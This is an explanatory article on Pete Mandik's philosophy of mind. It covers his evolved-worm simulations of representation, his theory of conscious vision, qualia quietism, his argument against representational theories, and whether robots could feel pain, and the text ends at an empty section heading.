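# Pete Mandik on Machine Consciousness, Illusionism and Mind Uploading

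## Mandik's career and his account of how brains and machines represent

Pete Mandik is a philosopher of mind at William Paterson University in Wayne, New Jersey. He writes about consciousness, about how brains represent the world, and about what follows for robots and for people who hope to copy their minds into computers. He holds that the word "qualia", used for the felt qualities of experience, means too little for the existence of qualia to be worth affirming or denying. He also thinks that the case for robots feeling pain is stronger than the best case against it, and that believing one could survive a mind upload gives a Darwinian advantage whether or not the belief is true. He published these views mostly in the 2010s. In the decade before, much of his work was on the more basic question of what makes a state of a brain or a machine stand for something else.

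Mandik earned his doctorate in 2000 at Washington University in St. Louis, in a programme that combined philosophy, neuroscience and psychology. His dissertation, *Objective Subjectivity*, examined what it means for a thought or an experience to be objective or subjective. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2020), he joined William Paterson the same year, became a full professor in 2011 and became chair of the department in 2017. His later publications listed on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, include the 2022 second edition of his textbook *This Is Philosophy of Mind* and a 2023 article about imagined brain implants that would let people adjust their own moods. For a wider public, he runs an academic blog, Brain Hammer, and publishes YouTube videos and newsletter posts. He also co-hosted SpaceTimeMind, a philosophy and science podcast, with the philosopher Richard Brown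 from March 2014 to October 2015, and in 2015 began drawing Mind Chunks, a monthly comic strip for the philosophy blog Daily Nous.

A *mental representation* is a state of a brain or machine that stands for something and so can be accurate or inaccurate, such as a memory that there is beer in the refrigerator. *Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. *Phenomenal properties*, or qualia, are the supposed properties of an experience that make it "like something" to have it. According to the philosopher David Rosenthal's *higher-order thought theory*, a mental state is conscious when one has a suitable thought that one is in it.

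### Evolving animals in software

Neuroethologists study how nervous systems produce the natural behaviour of animals. Synthetic neuroethologists do this with artificial animals that they create. In *Synthetic Neuroethology*, Mandik (2002) used a computer to evolve three-dimensional swimming and walking creatures, each controlled by an artificial neural network, and studied how they found food. He called such simulations "prosthetically enhanced thought experiments". The phrase is apt because a simulated creature will fail to find food if it lacks a necessary mechanism, which exposes gaps that someone only imagining the creature might overlook.

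In an animal this small, one can also trace every connection from sensor to muscle. This helps with what Mandik calls the economy problem, which he took up in *Varieties of Representation in Evolved and Embodied Neural Networks* (2003; abstract on PhilPeople). A theory of representation might neatly separate a creature's states that stand for something from those that don't, yet fail to show why the distinction matters for explaining the creature's behaviour. Solving the economy problem means showing that the states the theory picks out as representations help cause that behaviour.

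As a worked example, Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin, in *Evolving Artificial Minds and Brains* (2007), modelled the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which finds food by chemotaxis, moving toward higher concentrations of a chemical. An animal with a sensor on each side could do this easily, because the sensor nearer the source responds more strongly. The difference between the two gives the direction, and a simple link from sensors to steering muscles can turn the animal that way. With one sensor there is no difference to use, and a source three feet to the left produces the same reading as one three feet to the right. Mandik and colleagues compare this to walking in fog so thick that you can tell how dense it is where you stand but not where it thins. If you remember that the fog was denser a while ago, and know you have been walking, you can infer that you are on your way out.

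The real worm has four chemical sensors but seems to steer as though it had one. It still finds food after experimenters remove the two in its tail, and the two in its head sit too close together to register a useful difference. In 1999 Thomas Ferrée and Shawn Lockery showed that a model network of five neurons could steer a simulated worm up a gradient with a single sensor. They then boiled the network down to a rule, which one can write as

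turning rate = b + k₀C + k₁(dC/dt) + k₂(d²C/dt²) + …

where C is the concentration at the sensor, b is a constant bias toward turning, and each k is a weight. When they kept only b and the term in C, the worm swam in circles. When they added the term in dC/dt, the rate at which the concentration changes, the worm climbed the gradient, and it did so even after they dropped the term in C.

So the rate of change in concentration is what matters. Mandik and colleagues accept this but complain that the rule describes what the network computes, but not how. Computing a rate of change requires information about an earlier concentration, and the sensor registers only the current one. They hypothesized that recurrent connections, which feed a network's activity back into it, serve as a short-term memory by keeping a trace of earlier input. Lockery's laboratory had also noticed the feedback and proposed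 in 2004 that it regulates the delay between sensing and turning. Mandik and colleagues reply that a delay alone could not get a worm to its food.

They tested the idea in Framsticks, a program that simulates bodies, physics and Darwinian selection. They fixed the worm's body and wiring by hand and let only the connection strengths mutate. One part of the network sent a rhythmic signal to the swimming muscles, and the other steered using one sensory neuron, three interneurons and one output neuron. A worm's fitness was the distance it covered in its lifetime, which rewarded both speed and eating, since food prolonged life. They evolved four populations of each of three designs for 240 million steps of the program.

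| Steering network | Sensor | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Yes | Yes | Climbed the gradient, stayed near the peak and lived longer by feeding |
| Feed-forward | Yes | No | Gained nothing from the sensor |
| "Blind" recurrent | No | Yes | Swam fast but ate only what it bumped into |

The feed-forward worms are the interesting ones because they had a working sensor but did not benefit from it. However, four populations per design is a small sample, and cutting the feedback removes all of its effects, including any on timing. The experiment shows only that a worm built this way needs recurrence. The claim that the recurrence works as a memory is an interpretation, but a good one, because the fog analogy had already implied that a one-sensor animal would need a memory.

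### Whether the worm needs representations at all

Mandik and colleagues say that in the successful worm, sensor activity represents the present concentration, the recurrent signal represents the past concentration, and output neuron activity represents a level of muscle contraction. They explain this with two relations, information and isomorphism. A state carries *information* about something when the two reliably correlate through cause and effect. An *isomorphism* is a one-to-one mapping between two sets that preserves the relations within each, as when taller columns of mercury always go with higher temperatures.

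On their account, representation requires information, because the blind and feed-forward worms fail just where the information is missing. Isomorphism comes with the information. If one level of neural activity can signal one concentration, a slightly higher level can signal a slightly higher concentration, and they find it hard to see how evolution could produce the signalling without the ordering. They also require that the creature be able to use the distinction. Activity in a feed-forward worm's sensor correlates with past as well as present concentrations, but the worm can't tell past from present, so they don't credit it with representing the past.

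The account looks weakest on error. A representation can be inaccurate, but a correlation either holds or doesn't, and the worm experiments don't settle what would make a worm's memory wrong rather than absent. Mandik and colleagues also address the related puzzle of how anyone can represent something that doesn't exist, such as a gold mountain. They suggest that such a representation has no content, however things seem to the person who has it, and that it affects behaviour only through its physical properties.

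Some roboticists deny that simple creatures represent anything. Around 1990, Rodney Brooks and Randall Beer also started from the simplest intelligent behaviour, and argued that one can explain it without representations. Sensors drive muscles, the muscles move the body, the movement changes what the sensors register, and nothing in this loop has to stand for anything. That seems a reasonable description of the two-sensor animal. The one-sensor worm is harder to describe this way because its turning depends on an earlier concentration that is no longer present, so something inside the worm has to stand in for it. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call problems of this sort "representation hungry", and the reply to Brooks and Beer depends on chemotaxis being one of them.

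An opponent can accept the whole wiring diagram, including the fading trace that affects the worm's steering, and still say that calling the trace a representation of past concentration adds nothing. Mandik and colleagues insist that it adds a real relation between the trace and the world outside the worm. This seems right as far as it goes, because the wiring explains why the worm turns when it does, but to explain why turning then leads to food one has to mention what the trace correlates with. A related worry came up in 2002, when Mandik and Rick Grush argued against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that skilled action involves representations. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they faced the objection that if the only representation is some global state of the organism, the notion is too weak to explain much. The worm's representations are at least not global in this way, since one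 can point to the neuron or connection involved.

The simulations therefore solve the economy problem for one animal and one task. It is much less clear how far this solution extends to a person's beliefs about refrigerators, since no one can trace those from sensor to muscle. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Andrew Richmond criticizes philosophers for rushing to define neural representation before asking what the notion lets scientists do or explain. His criticism mostly doesn't apply to Mandik and colleagues, because they start with explanations that use the notion and define it only at the end.

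### Consciousness between two kinds of representation

Cases from human vision show that a person can represent something without being conscious of it. Mandik reviews several of these cases in *The Neurophilosophy of Consciousness* (2007). The chapter mainly surveys other people's theories, but it also sets out the questions and much of the brain science that his own theory uses. Neurophilosophy is philosophy of mind that uses detailed findings of neuroscience as premises. Mandik wants it to explain how conscious mental states differ from unconscious ones, what one is conscious of in a conscious state, and what makes it like something to be in that state.

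In blindsight, people with damage to the primary visual cortex (V1) may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they detect motion or wavelength there better than chance when experimenters make them guess. Motion-induced blindness is a milder version that readers can try on themselves. If you stare at the centre of a screen on which blue dots move behind three yellow ones, yellow dots will seem to vanish, though they never leave the screen. The brain apparently continues to represent them. When experimenters replace the dots with two overlapping circles, a whole circle can vanish at once, and the brain groups parts into wholes only fairly late in visual processing. Mandik takes both conditions to involve states that represent a stimulus without being conscious.

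To explain what more consciousness takes, Mandik uses a distinction from his dissertation. An *egocentric* representation places things relative to the viewer, for example a cup on my left with its handle toward me. An *allocentric* representation leaves the viewer out and registers only that there is a cup. In *Mental Representation and the Subjectivity of Consciousness*, Mandik (2001) compared the representations in sensory experience with pictures, which can show a scene from a point of view. According to course slides from UC San Diego, he also uses evidence from Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper's studies of mental rotation. The time people took to judge whether two objects were the same depended on the amount of rotation between them, which suggests that people represent objects from a viewpoint and have to turn them in imagination.

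The visual system processes information in stages, from egocentric to allocentric representations. Cells in V1 respond to features such as a line at a particular angle at one spot on the retina. Later areas combine these features into shapes and depth. Later still, in the inferior temporal cortex, cells respond to the same object from many angles. In *Control Consciousness*, Mandik (2010) locates conscious vision in the middle of this hierarchy. On his Allocentric-Egocentric Interface theory, a conscious state must be at an intermediate level, since a conscious view of a coffee cup shows it at a definite angle but does not register every change of light on each retina. The state must also involve recurrence, in which a more egocentric and a more allocentric representation act on each other.

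Mandik relies on two findings to support the recurrence condition. Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh suppressed conscious vision by using precisely timed magnetic pulses to disrupt feedback in the visual system while sparing the forward flow of signals. Victor Lamme and colleagues suggested that the brains of animals under general anaesthetic still respond to stimuli, but with forward activity only. Jesse Prinz's theory also puts consciousness at the intermediate level, but it requires attention rather than recurrence. The egocentric half of Mandik's account is disputed too. Some researchers hold that vision for action and conscious vision are separate systems, and some think this threatens the idea that visual experience places things relative to the perceiver. The philosopher Robert Briscoe reviewed the main evidence and argued that it is consistent with egocentric experience.

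The theory also covers the experience of being in control of one's actions. People can be aware of moving an anaesthetised limb, so this experience can't consist only of sensations from the limb. Mandik places it at the middle of the motor hierarchy, roughly the premotor cortex, and suggests that recurrence there serves a purpose familiar from engineering. A copy of the outgoing command goes to an internal model of the body, which returns a prediction to the controller without the delay of waiting for the limb. Prinz accepts the internal model but treats its prediction as a sensory image. Mandik objects that the model receives no sensory input, and that a purely sensory view can't explain how we tell imagining from seeing. You can rotate an imagined apple at will, but you have to move to do the same to an apple on the table. He thinks we experience this difference because we experience control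 itself.

### What the theory would imply for a machine

Mandik draws no conclusion about machines in *Control Consciousness*, so the following is an inference. His theory describes conscious states by their level in a hierarchy, by the feedback they take part in and by what they represent. An engineer could build the hierarchy and the feedback. Representation would come too, if information and isomorphism are enough for it, since even the simulated worm had those. Believers in qualia often describe them as intrinsic to an experience and fully knowable only by the person who has it, and on that description a machine could copy all the relations and still lack the qualia. In 2010 Mandik left no room for this, because he identified what an experience is like with what it represents. (He later came to doubt that terms such as "phenomenal character" say enough to be worth using in a theory.)

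On a functionalist reading, the theory implies that an artificial visual system would have conscious states if its egocentric and allocentric levels influenced each other in the right way. A strictly feed-forward system would have none, even if it recognised cups well. The worm would probably have none either, because it has feedback but no hierarchy.

One can resist this by taking the word "neural" strictly. Mandik identifies conscious control with activity in a brain's motor hierarchy, and one could accept this but deny that activity in silicon counts. The evidence doesn't settle the matter either. The experiments with magnetic pulses and anaesthetics suggest that brains need recurrence for conscious vision. But calling a machine conscious on this theory requires knowing that recurrence at the intermediate level is enough, and switching it off in people and animals can't show that.

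## Why Mandik neither affirms nor denies qualia

Someone who believes in qualia could accept all of Mandik's theory of conscious vision and still ask whether a machine built to match it would have qualia. In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, Mandik (2016) argued that "qualia" and its synonyms have too little content for such questions to be worth answering either way. He was replying to the philosopher Keith Frankish, who had defended *illusionism* in the same journal issue.

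Frankish accepts that people have experiences in a functional sense, as states that the senses produce. *Phenomenal realists* add that these experiences have phenomenal properties. Radical realists think explaining these properties would require a drastic change in our theories, while conservative realists hope to explain them without one. Frankish denies that experiences have phenomenal properties. His view, illusionism, is that introspection misrepresents experiences as having them, and that researchers should try to explain why. He thinks the serious choice is between radical realism and illusionism, and Mandik says he would side with Frankish if those were the only options.

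### What the illusion is an illusion of

Mandik first objects to the word "phenomenal", a technical term with no ordinary English equivalent. Unlike mathematicians and physicists, who define their technical terms explicitly, philosophers only offer other technical terms in its place. "Qualitative" can't just mean "relating to qualities", because qualities are properties, and everything has properties. "Feely", which Frankish puts in scare quotes, can't have its everyday sense either, since that covers temperatures and textures but not the difference between seeing blue and seeing green.

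People use "what it's like" outside philosophy, which makes it seem more promising, but pop stars who sing about knowing what it's like to fall in love give little sign of attributing a peculiar kind of property to a mental state. As far as Mandik knows, only philosophers of mind go from "what it's like" to "there is something it's like". So each term is explained using the others, and someone who didn't already know what a phenomenal property was could read all the explanations without finding out.

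Realists can try to explain what they mean by "qualia" by asking people to look inward and notice properties like *that*. This may fail, as in Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of people who each have a private box and call its contents a "beetle", though the boxes might hold different things or nothing. Still, realists think there is something to point at, so by their own standards they have said what they mean. Illusionists can't do the same, because they think nothing is there. They could say that the illusion is of whatever realists are talking about, but this works only if realists are all talking about the same thing.

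Frankish had prepared for a different problem: where a representation of phenomenal properties gets its content. If no experience has such properties, the content can't come from causal contact with real examples. Mandik points out that explaining how a representation comes to be about cows and not horses, for example, is a different task from saying whether it is about cows, horses or something else. He is asking Frankish to say what representations of phenomenal properties are about, and even a complete theory of how brains represent nonexistent things wouldn't answer that.

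Mandik's objection to the word "phenomenal" works only if people can neither define it nor fix its meaning by example. The lack of a definition isn't enough, since plenty of good words, such as "sour", are learned without one. Illusionists clearly can't fix the meaning by example, because they think there are no examples. His case against realists rests only on the possibility that they are pointing at nothing, or at different things, and he doesn't show that they are.

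### What counts as an illusion

Frankish sometimes describes phenomenal properties in words from outside the circle, such as "anomalous" and "magical". These words give some idea of what the illusion is of, but Mandik's second objection is that hardly anyone seems to suffer from it. By contrast, the Müller-Lyer illusion and the Monty Hall problem are a simple picture and a simple story that reliably mislead people. In the first, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In the second, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host then opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Most people think switching makes no difference, although it raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three.

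George, on the other hand, is merely wrong when he believes his keys are in his briefcase but has left them on his desk. The difference doesn't depend on how many people hold the belief. Many people have believed that 1 is a prime number, but no easily described situation reliably produces that belief.

Stage magic passes this test because the ball seems to vanish even to people who know it's a trick. Mandik doubts that introspection passes it. When it seems to him that he is seeing green, it doesn't also seem to him that his experience breaks the laws of nature. Some people do find it magical that brain activity could give rise to a vivid blue, but they reach that view by comparing the experience with a theory about brains. Mandik thinks this reaction takes too much philosophical sophistication to count as an illusion.

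Some evidence supports Mandik. In 2010 Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery reported experiments suggesting that philosophers and ordinary people conceive of subjective experience in markedly different ways. But they were studying what people already think, and an illusion needs only a stimulus that would mislead them. The Monty Hall problem is awkward for Mandik here, because people get it wrong by reasoning about a story. If most newcomers who were told about a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen red quickly concluded that experience involves something non-physical, that would look a lot like a cognitive illusion by Mandik's own standard. His paper has no data on whether they would.

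### From meta-illusionism to quietism

*Meta-illusionism* rejects phenomenal realism and adds that no one is under the illusion that there are phenomenal properties. Mandik modelled it on Georges Rey's "meta-atheism", the view that nobody really believes in God, whatever they claim. He was reluctant to adopt the name because it also suggests that illusionists are themselves under an illusion. If a mistake confined to a few philosophers isn't systematic enough to be an illusion, then Frankish's mistake isn't one either. Meta-illusionism also faces a difficulty that Mandik doesn't mention. It still denies that there are phenomenal properties, and if the term "phenomenal properties" has too little content, so does the denial.

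He therefore prefers *qualia quietism*, the view that terms such as "qualia" and "phenomenal properties" have too little content for anyone to say anything informative by affirming or denying that such things exist. He gives the same answer, "No comment", to whether one should affirm them, deny them, or call them an illusion.

Mandik declines to affirm or deny only claims that use the words in the circle. He still uses "conscious", "experience" and "conscious experience" in the functional senses that Frankish also accepts. For example, people can usually tell whether they saw or felt that a piece of metal was hot, and if they felt it, he is happy to say that the experience seemed tactile to them and not visual. The functional words aren't very precise either. SelfAwarePatterns' *Solving a problem requires not banishing the possible solutions* (2023), a blog post sympathetic to Mandik, describes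 consciousness as a "hazy and imprecise collection of functional capabilities". Unlike the words in the circle, though, a functional term becomes more precise when one says which capabilities one means.

Mandik restated the view in a 2025 newsletter post, *The Qualia Quietism Manifesto*. According to *Mandik's Qualia Quietism*, an entry on the website of Closer To Truth, a television series about science and philosophy, he had become dissatisfied with the 2016 wording because it made "qualia" sound like a word that repels meaning. In the manifesto he also complains that the word has too many meanings. Some philosophers use it for properties of experiences, others for the experiences themselves, and others for the things experienced.

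Mandik also argues that nobody would miss the word "qualia", because there are better questions to ask. When people see red, are they ever aware of properties of their own mental state, or only of red things? Does the state represent red conceptually, or more as a picture would? Must something be a biological organism to see red, or could an artefact do so? Does seeing red allow people to have justified beliefs that no one else can have? He can ask all of this without mentioning qualia. But the last question is close to what many realists wanted to know, so much of the old dispute may remain without the word.

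### The Unicorn argument

Quietism leaves Mandik needing an account of consciousness that does without qualia, and two earlier papers go some way towards one. Mandik (2009), in *Beware of the Unicorn*, attacked two kinds of theory that explain consciousness by representation. Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory is one, since the thought represents the state that it makes conscious. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye hold instead that the redness of a tomato becomes a phenomenal property when an experience represents it in the right way. Both kinds of theory need there to be such a property as *being represented*, and Mandik argues that there isn't one. He starts from three claims that can't all be true:

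1. Relations hold only between things that exist.
2. There are mental representations of things that don't exist.
3. Representation is a relation between what does the representing and what it represents.

Mandik keeps the first two and rejects the third. Someone can think about unicorns, but the thought isn't related to any unicorn. If being represented were a property, a thing could have it only by standing in a relation of this kind, so nothing has it. So being represented doesn't make any mental state conscious or any property phenomenal.

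An obvious objection is that people often think about things that do exist. If Mandik thinks about the coffee cup in his hand, the cup seems to have the property of being thought about. He answers with the idiom "kick the bucket". People can die with no bucket present, so dying isn't something one does to a bucket, even when someone happens to die while literally kicking one. His thought also bears many relations to the cup, and he sees no way to single one out as *the* representing relation except by saying that it holds because the thought is about the cup, which brings back the third claim.

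A defender of Rosenthal might say instead that a higher-order thought has content only if its target exists. Mandik asks us to suppose that seeing red is identical to a certain pattern of activity in visual area V4. If the content of the thought were the state it referred to, then anyone who thought "I am seeing red" would also be thinking that V4 was active in that way, even though most people have never heard of V4.

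How convincing this is depends on the second claim, which Mandik had treated differently two years earlier. In the paper on simulated worms, he and his colleagues suggested that a representation of a gold mountain has no content, which a defender of Rosenthal could use against him. The worm's representations also depended on correlation, which is a relation. This second tension is milder, because in the 2009 paper Mandik allows that thinking about unicorns might require some relation to real horses and horned animals. He denies only that representing a unicorn consists in that relation.

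### Consciousness as a matter of what one thinks

Rosenthal's theory can survive the Unicorn argument if we read it as non-relational. On this reading, a higher-order thought is enough for a conscious state. If it seems to someone, in thought, that they are seeing red, then their consciousness is of seeing red, even if the visual state the thought describes doesn't exist. Rosenthal says something close to this in reply to critics who ask about higher-order thoughts with no target.

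In *Conscious-State Anti-Realism* (2015), Mandik argues that this reading turns Rosenthal's theory into Daniel Dennett's. The abstract on PhilPeople describes realism about consciousness as the claims that consciousness exists and that it exists independently in some interesting sense. Mandik reads Dennett as accepting the first claim and denying the second. On this view, nobody has a conscious experience without believing they are having it.

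The argument uses a visual effect called colour phi. A green circle flashes on a screen and a red one flashes nearby an instant later. People report a single circle that moves and changes colour midway, although their brains couldn't have registered the red before the second flash. Dennett describes two possible explanations. In the one he calls Orwellian, people accurately experience two stationary circles and then form a false memory of movement. In the one he calls Stalinesque, the brain first gathers the information unconsciously and then assembles a false experience, which people remember accurately.

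We can't tell the two apart by introspection, because it leads to the same judgement either way. A perfect brain scan could show which representations occurred and when, but not which were conscious. Dennett and Mandik conclude that there is no real difference, and that being conscious of the moving circle is just believing that one experienced it. Rosenthal could resist this conclusion if the higher-order thought were really related to one set of visual states and not another, but on the non-relational reading it isn't.

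Realists will object that a question can have an answer even if no evidence could settle it, and they have a point. But Mandik's argument about Rosenthal doesn't depend on denying this. If the content of the higher-order thought determines what one is conscious of, and that content is the same in both explanations, then Rosenthal has to agree with Dennett about this case.

### Whether quietism fits his earlier work

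Mandik can combine quietism with this account of consciousness, since a belief about one's own experience is a state with causes and effects. His earlier claims about phenomenal character are harder to reconcile with quietism. One premise of the Unicorn argument is that some properties have the property of being phenomenal, and in 2009 Mandik thought this too tame to need defending. In another abstract on PhilPeople, he argues that if one knows one isn't a zombie (an imaginary duplicate of a person that lacks phenomenal consciousness), then phenomenal character is a certain kind of conceptualized egocentric content. By his 2016 standards, the term "phenomenal" can't support an informative claim like this.

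Mandik's use of this vocabulary can be read charitably. The zombie argument is advice to reductionists about how to answer opponents who use it, and when Mandik said that phenomenal character is a kind of content, he was at least trying to connect the term to something outside the circle. A quietist could keep his account of content and drop the term "phenomenal character". The half of the Unicorn argument aimed at Rosenthal would survive, because it needs only the word "conscious", but the half aimed at Dretske and Tye would no longer be about anything.

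Even so, Mandik seems to have changed his mind, though his vocabulary didn't change all at once. In 2016 he saw no use for the word "phenomenal", yet in a 2017 chapter, *Cognitive Approaches to Phenomenal Consciousness*, he called theories like Rosenthal's and Dennett's the most promising approaches to understanding "phenomenal consciousness".

This history makes him hard to classify. Closer To Truth lists him under eliminativism and illusionism, but says that on his view phenomenal states are "real, physical states in the brain". Neither the classification nor the description fits the 2016 paper, in which he departs from illusionism and declines to assert that anything has phenomenal properties. In the manifesto he rejects both realism and eliminativism about qualia, and adds that he isn't a physicalist. The entry also attributes to him the view that conscious states are conscious because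 they represent themselves. That is almost certainly wrong, at least for his work since 2009, because *Beware of the Unicorn* includes self-representational theories among those it argues against. The entry supports the attribution with quotations from a 2005 work that is missing from its list of references.

### Defining qualia by example, or as appearances

If the trouble with "phenomenal" is that philosophers define it only by its synonyms, one could try using examples instead. Eric Schwitzgebel takes this approach in "An Innocent and Wonderful Definition of Consciousness", a chapter of *The Weirdness of the World*. He lists clear cases, such as pains, sights and vivid mental images, and contrasts them with things in the body that nobody experiences, such as the growth of fingernails. Readers are meant to notice the obvious difference. The definition is innocent because it doesn't require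 the difference to be non-physical or beyond doubt.

Giving examples is a better reply than asking people to look inward, because people learn most words from examples. But Mandik can accept every example on the list. He agrees that people have conscious experiences, and he can describe functionally how these differ from nonconscious processes, since people can notice and report their pains but not the growth of their nails. The examples don't show that "phenomenal" names a further property. If Schwitzgebel doesn't mean a further property, he and Mandik disagree mainly about which word to use.

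A commenter on Doubtology, a philosophy newsletter, describes the stalemate that tends to follow. The commenter quotes David Chalmers, who holds that the "hard problem" of explaining consciousness needs only "the basic fact that there is something it is like to be us". The commenter cites François Kammerer for the illusionist reply that such definitions contain more assumptions than they appear to. On the commenter's reading of Frankish, the illusion is a false judgement that mental states have some added property, such as being ineffable or impossible to doubt.

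That reading gives Mandik a partial account of what the illusion is an illusion of. In 2016 he had already objected that such descriptions are partial at best, and that no believer in phenomenal properties would accept them as a definition. The objection seems too demanding. An illusionist needs to describe a mistake that people make, which doesn't require a definition that realists would accept.

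Doubtology's *Kanting qualia*, a response to Mandik's manifesto, tries a different repair. It borrows two terms from Kant, who called things as we experience them phenomena and things as they are apart from our experience noumena. On this view, phenomenal properties are properties of the world as it appears to someone, and they needn't be ineffable or non-physical. A working zombie becomes impossible, because a creature to which nothing appeared could tell a tomato from a potato only by luck. Denying phenomenal properties in this sense would mean denying that the world appears to anyone.

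Mandik published a rejoinder, which Doubtology's *Qualifying Qualia* quotes at length. He objects that the contrast with noumena doesn't help, because Kant defines noumena only as what lies outside appearances. Someone who learns that zorbs aren't blorbs still doesn't know what a zorb is. He also distinguishes two senses of "appear". Something appears to be a tree in the *doxastic* sense if one is inclined to believe that it is a tree. The phenomenal sense is meant to involve more than this. Mandik argues that only doxastic appearances could be impossible to doubt, because doubting is itself a belief-like state. So the Kantian defence seems certain because of the doxastic sense, which is not the one realists need.

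The author answers that phenomenal appearances might be those with a perceptual format, such as the picture-like content of vision. This breaks the circle, but it does so by giving "phenomenal" a meaning that a functionalist could accept. Across the two posts, the author also considers locating phenomenal properties in the mind, in the outside world, in both, and in the having of concepts, which lends some support to Mandik's complaint that people's views vary widely. The author replies that Newton and Einstein had very different theories of gravity without changing the subject. That is true, but both could point to falling objects and planetary orbits as things to explain. Realists, illusionists and quietists can agree on what people report about their experiences, but on little else.

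In the exchange, the author also challenges Mandik's apparent view that doxastic appearances are all we need. Perception probably evolved before belief, the author points out, so some creatures may have had perceptual appearances without doxastic ones. Mandik's earlier work suggests an answer. His simulated worm represents chemical concentrations without believing anything, and people with blindsight respond to things they say they can't see. So representation without belief is possible, but neither case gives much reason to think that anything *appears* to the worm or the patient.

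The Müller-Lyer lines are a harder case for him. They still look unequal to a psychologist who has measured them many times and no longer feels any inclination to believe that they differ. Mandik could say that she still believes she is having an experience of unequal lines, and on Dennett's view that belief about herself is enough to make her conscious of them. But this would imply that an animal unable to think about its own experiences has no conscious ones.

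## Whether a robot could feel pain

Researchers could spare animals and people a lot of suffering by running painful experiments on elaborate robots, but only if the robots didn't suffer themselves. In *Robot Pain*, Mandik (2017) asks whether they could. He also counts AI programs, computer simulations of people and animals, and mind uploads (simulations based on brain scans) as robots. His question is about the first-person side of pain, which is pain as it appears to whoever is having it. He distinguishes this from the third-person side, which is the behaviour, such as wincing and complaining, that we rely on when we judge that someone else is in pain.

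Mandik picks what he considers the strongest argument on each side. Both involve imagining a case from the inside, because inspecting a machine from the outside settles little. Leibniz imagined exploring a complex mechanism and finding nothing in it that would explain perception. Mandik answers that such an explorer, even one small enough to travel through a brain, is still an outside observer in the relevant sense, so the mechanism might feel something the explorer can't see.

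### Searle's room, adapted to pain

The argument against robot pain adapts John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with an English manual that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to the ones that come in. People outside think someone in the room understands Chinese. Searle follows a program but understands none of the conversation, so running a program apparently isn't enough for understanding.

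Defenders of AI often give the "systems reply". They say Searle is only one part of what runs the program, and that the whole system, including the manual and the cards, may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle responded by imagining that he memorises the manual and works outside the room. Now he seems to be the whole system, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

Mandik builds the pain version on this second scenario. Doctors numb Searle to pain but leave him awake. He memorises a program for behaving like someone in pain, watches for pokes and prods to his body, and acts out the right reactions. The argument then goes:

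1. If robot pain is possible, there is some program that would put anyone who ran it in pain, just by their running it.
2. Searle can run any program without its seeming to him that he is in pain.
3. If it doesn't seem to someone that they are in pain, they aren't in pain.
4. So Searle can run any program without being in pain as a result.
5. So robot pain is impossible.

Mandik thinks the third premise is the most questionable. But memorising the program doesn't answer the systems reply as well as he suggests. A defender of AI can say that the system is now inside Searle but still isn't identical to him. If running the program produced a pain, the pain might belong to that system, and Searle would know only that he was following rules.

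### Replacing neurons with chips

The argument for robot pain adapts a thought experiment best known from David Chalmers's work in the 1990s. Surgeons replace the neurons of a man called NaturalPete with microchips, one at a time. A chip can't share every causal property of a neuron, because silicon differs chemically from living tissue. But neurons respond to only some of their neighbours' properties, and a chip has to copy only those. The result is RobotPete, a *coarse-grained causal isomorph* of NaturalPete, which means that his parts interact as NaturalPete's neurons did but differ in finer physical detail.

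If someone simply showed us RobotPete, we would have only third-person evidence about him. The gradual surgery lets us imagine going through the change ourselves. An anaesthetic may stop the pain during each operation, but then the drug has stopped it and not the chip. Whenever the patient is awake, we are supposed to imagine, it still seems to him that he is in pain. The argument is:

1. If being a coarse-grained causal isomorph of someone who feels pain is enough for feeling pain, then robot pain is possible.
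2. Surgeons could turn you into your own isomorph without its ever ceasing to seem to you that you are in pain.
3. If it seems to someone that they are in pain, they are in pain.
4. So being your isomorph is enough for feeling pain.
5. So robot pain is possible.

The fourth step is slightly too strong. The surgery shows at most that an isomorph with your history would feel pain, and a newly built copy might not. This doesn't undermine the conclusion, which requires only that one RobotPete feel pain.

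### Seeming to be in pain and being in pain

The Chinese room argument depends on *self-intimation*, the thesis that if someone is in pain, it seems to them that they are in pain. This is another way of stating the argument's third premise. The replacement argument depends on *incorrigibility*, the thesis that if it seems to someone that they are in pain, they are in pain. The two theses are converses, and neither implies the other.

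Self-intimation is false if there are unconscious pains. Someone absorbed in a film may stop noticing a headache, and on Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory the headache can continue unconsciously until the person again has a suitable thought about it. Mandik takes from Rosenthal three ways of being in pain:

| Is there a pain state? | Is there a higher-order thought about it? | Does it seem to one that one is in pain? | Result |
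|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Unconscious pain |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Conscious pain |
| No | Yes | Yes | Conscious pain, though the pain is "merely notional" |

The unconscious pain is a counterexample to self-intimation. The notional pain would be a counterexample to incorrigibility if it didn't count as being in pain. Mandik accepts that it wouldn't count on a relational reading of higher-order thought theory, but he and Rosenthal prefer the non-relational reading, on which the thought is enough for a conscious pain. So a higher-order thought theorist can reject self-intimation and keep incorrigibility. Mandik thinks a supporter of Searle would need to keep self-intimation and reject incorrigibility, and he sees no comparable basis for that.

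He concludes only that someone who adopts the higher-order thought theory is better placed to accept the replacement argument than the Chinese room argument. He says this falls far short of showing that either argument is sound or unsound, and that other people may prefer to attack the other premises.

Even the comparative claim is weaker than it looks, because Mandik set out to ask about *conscious* pain. A supporter of Searle can put the word "conscious" before "pain" throughout the argument. Self-intimation then becomes the claim that if someone is consciously in pain, it seems to them that they are. Higher-order thought theorists accept this, since they hold that a pain is conscious only when the person has a thought that they are in it, so the unnoticed headache no longer matters. Mandik expects his opponents to argue that all pains are conscious, but they can instead leave unconscious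 pains out of the argument.

Supporters of Searle don't have to reject incorrigibility either. Many people find it natural to say that seeming to yourself to be in pain is the same as being in pain. A supporter of Searle could agree with this but deny that anything would still seem any way to RobotPete.

### Whether anything would seem to RobotPete

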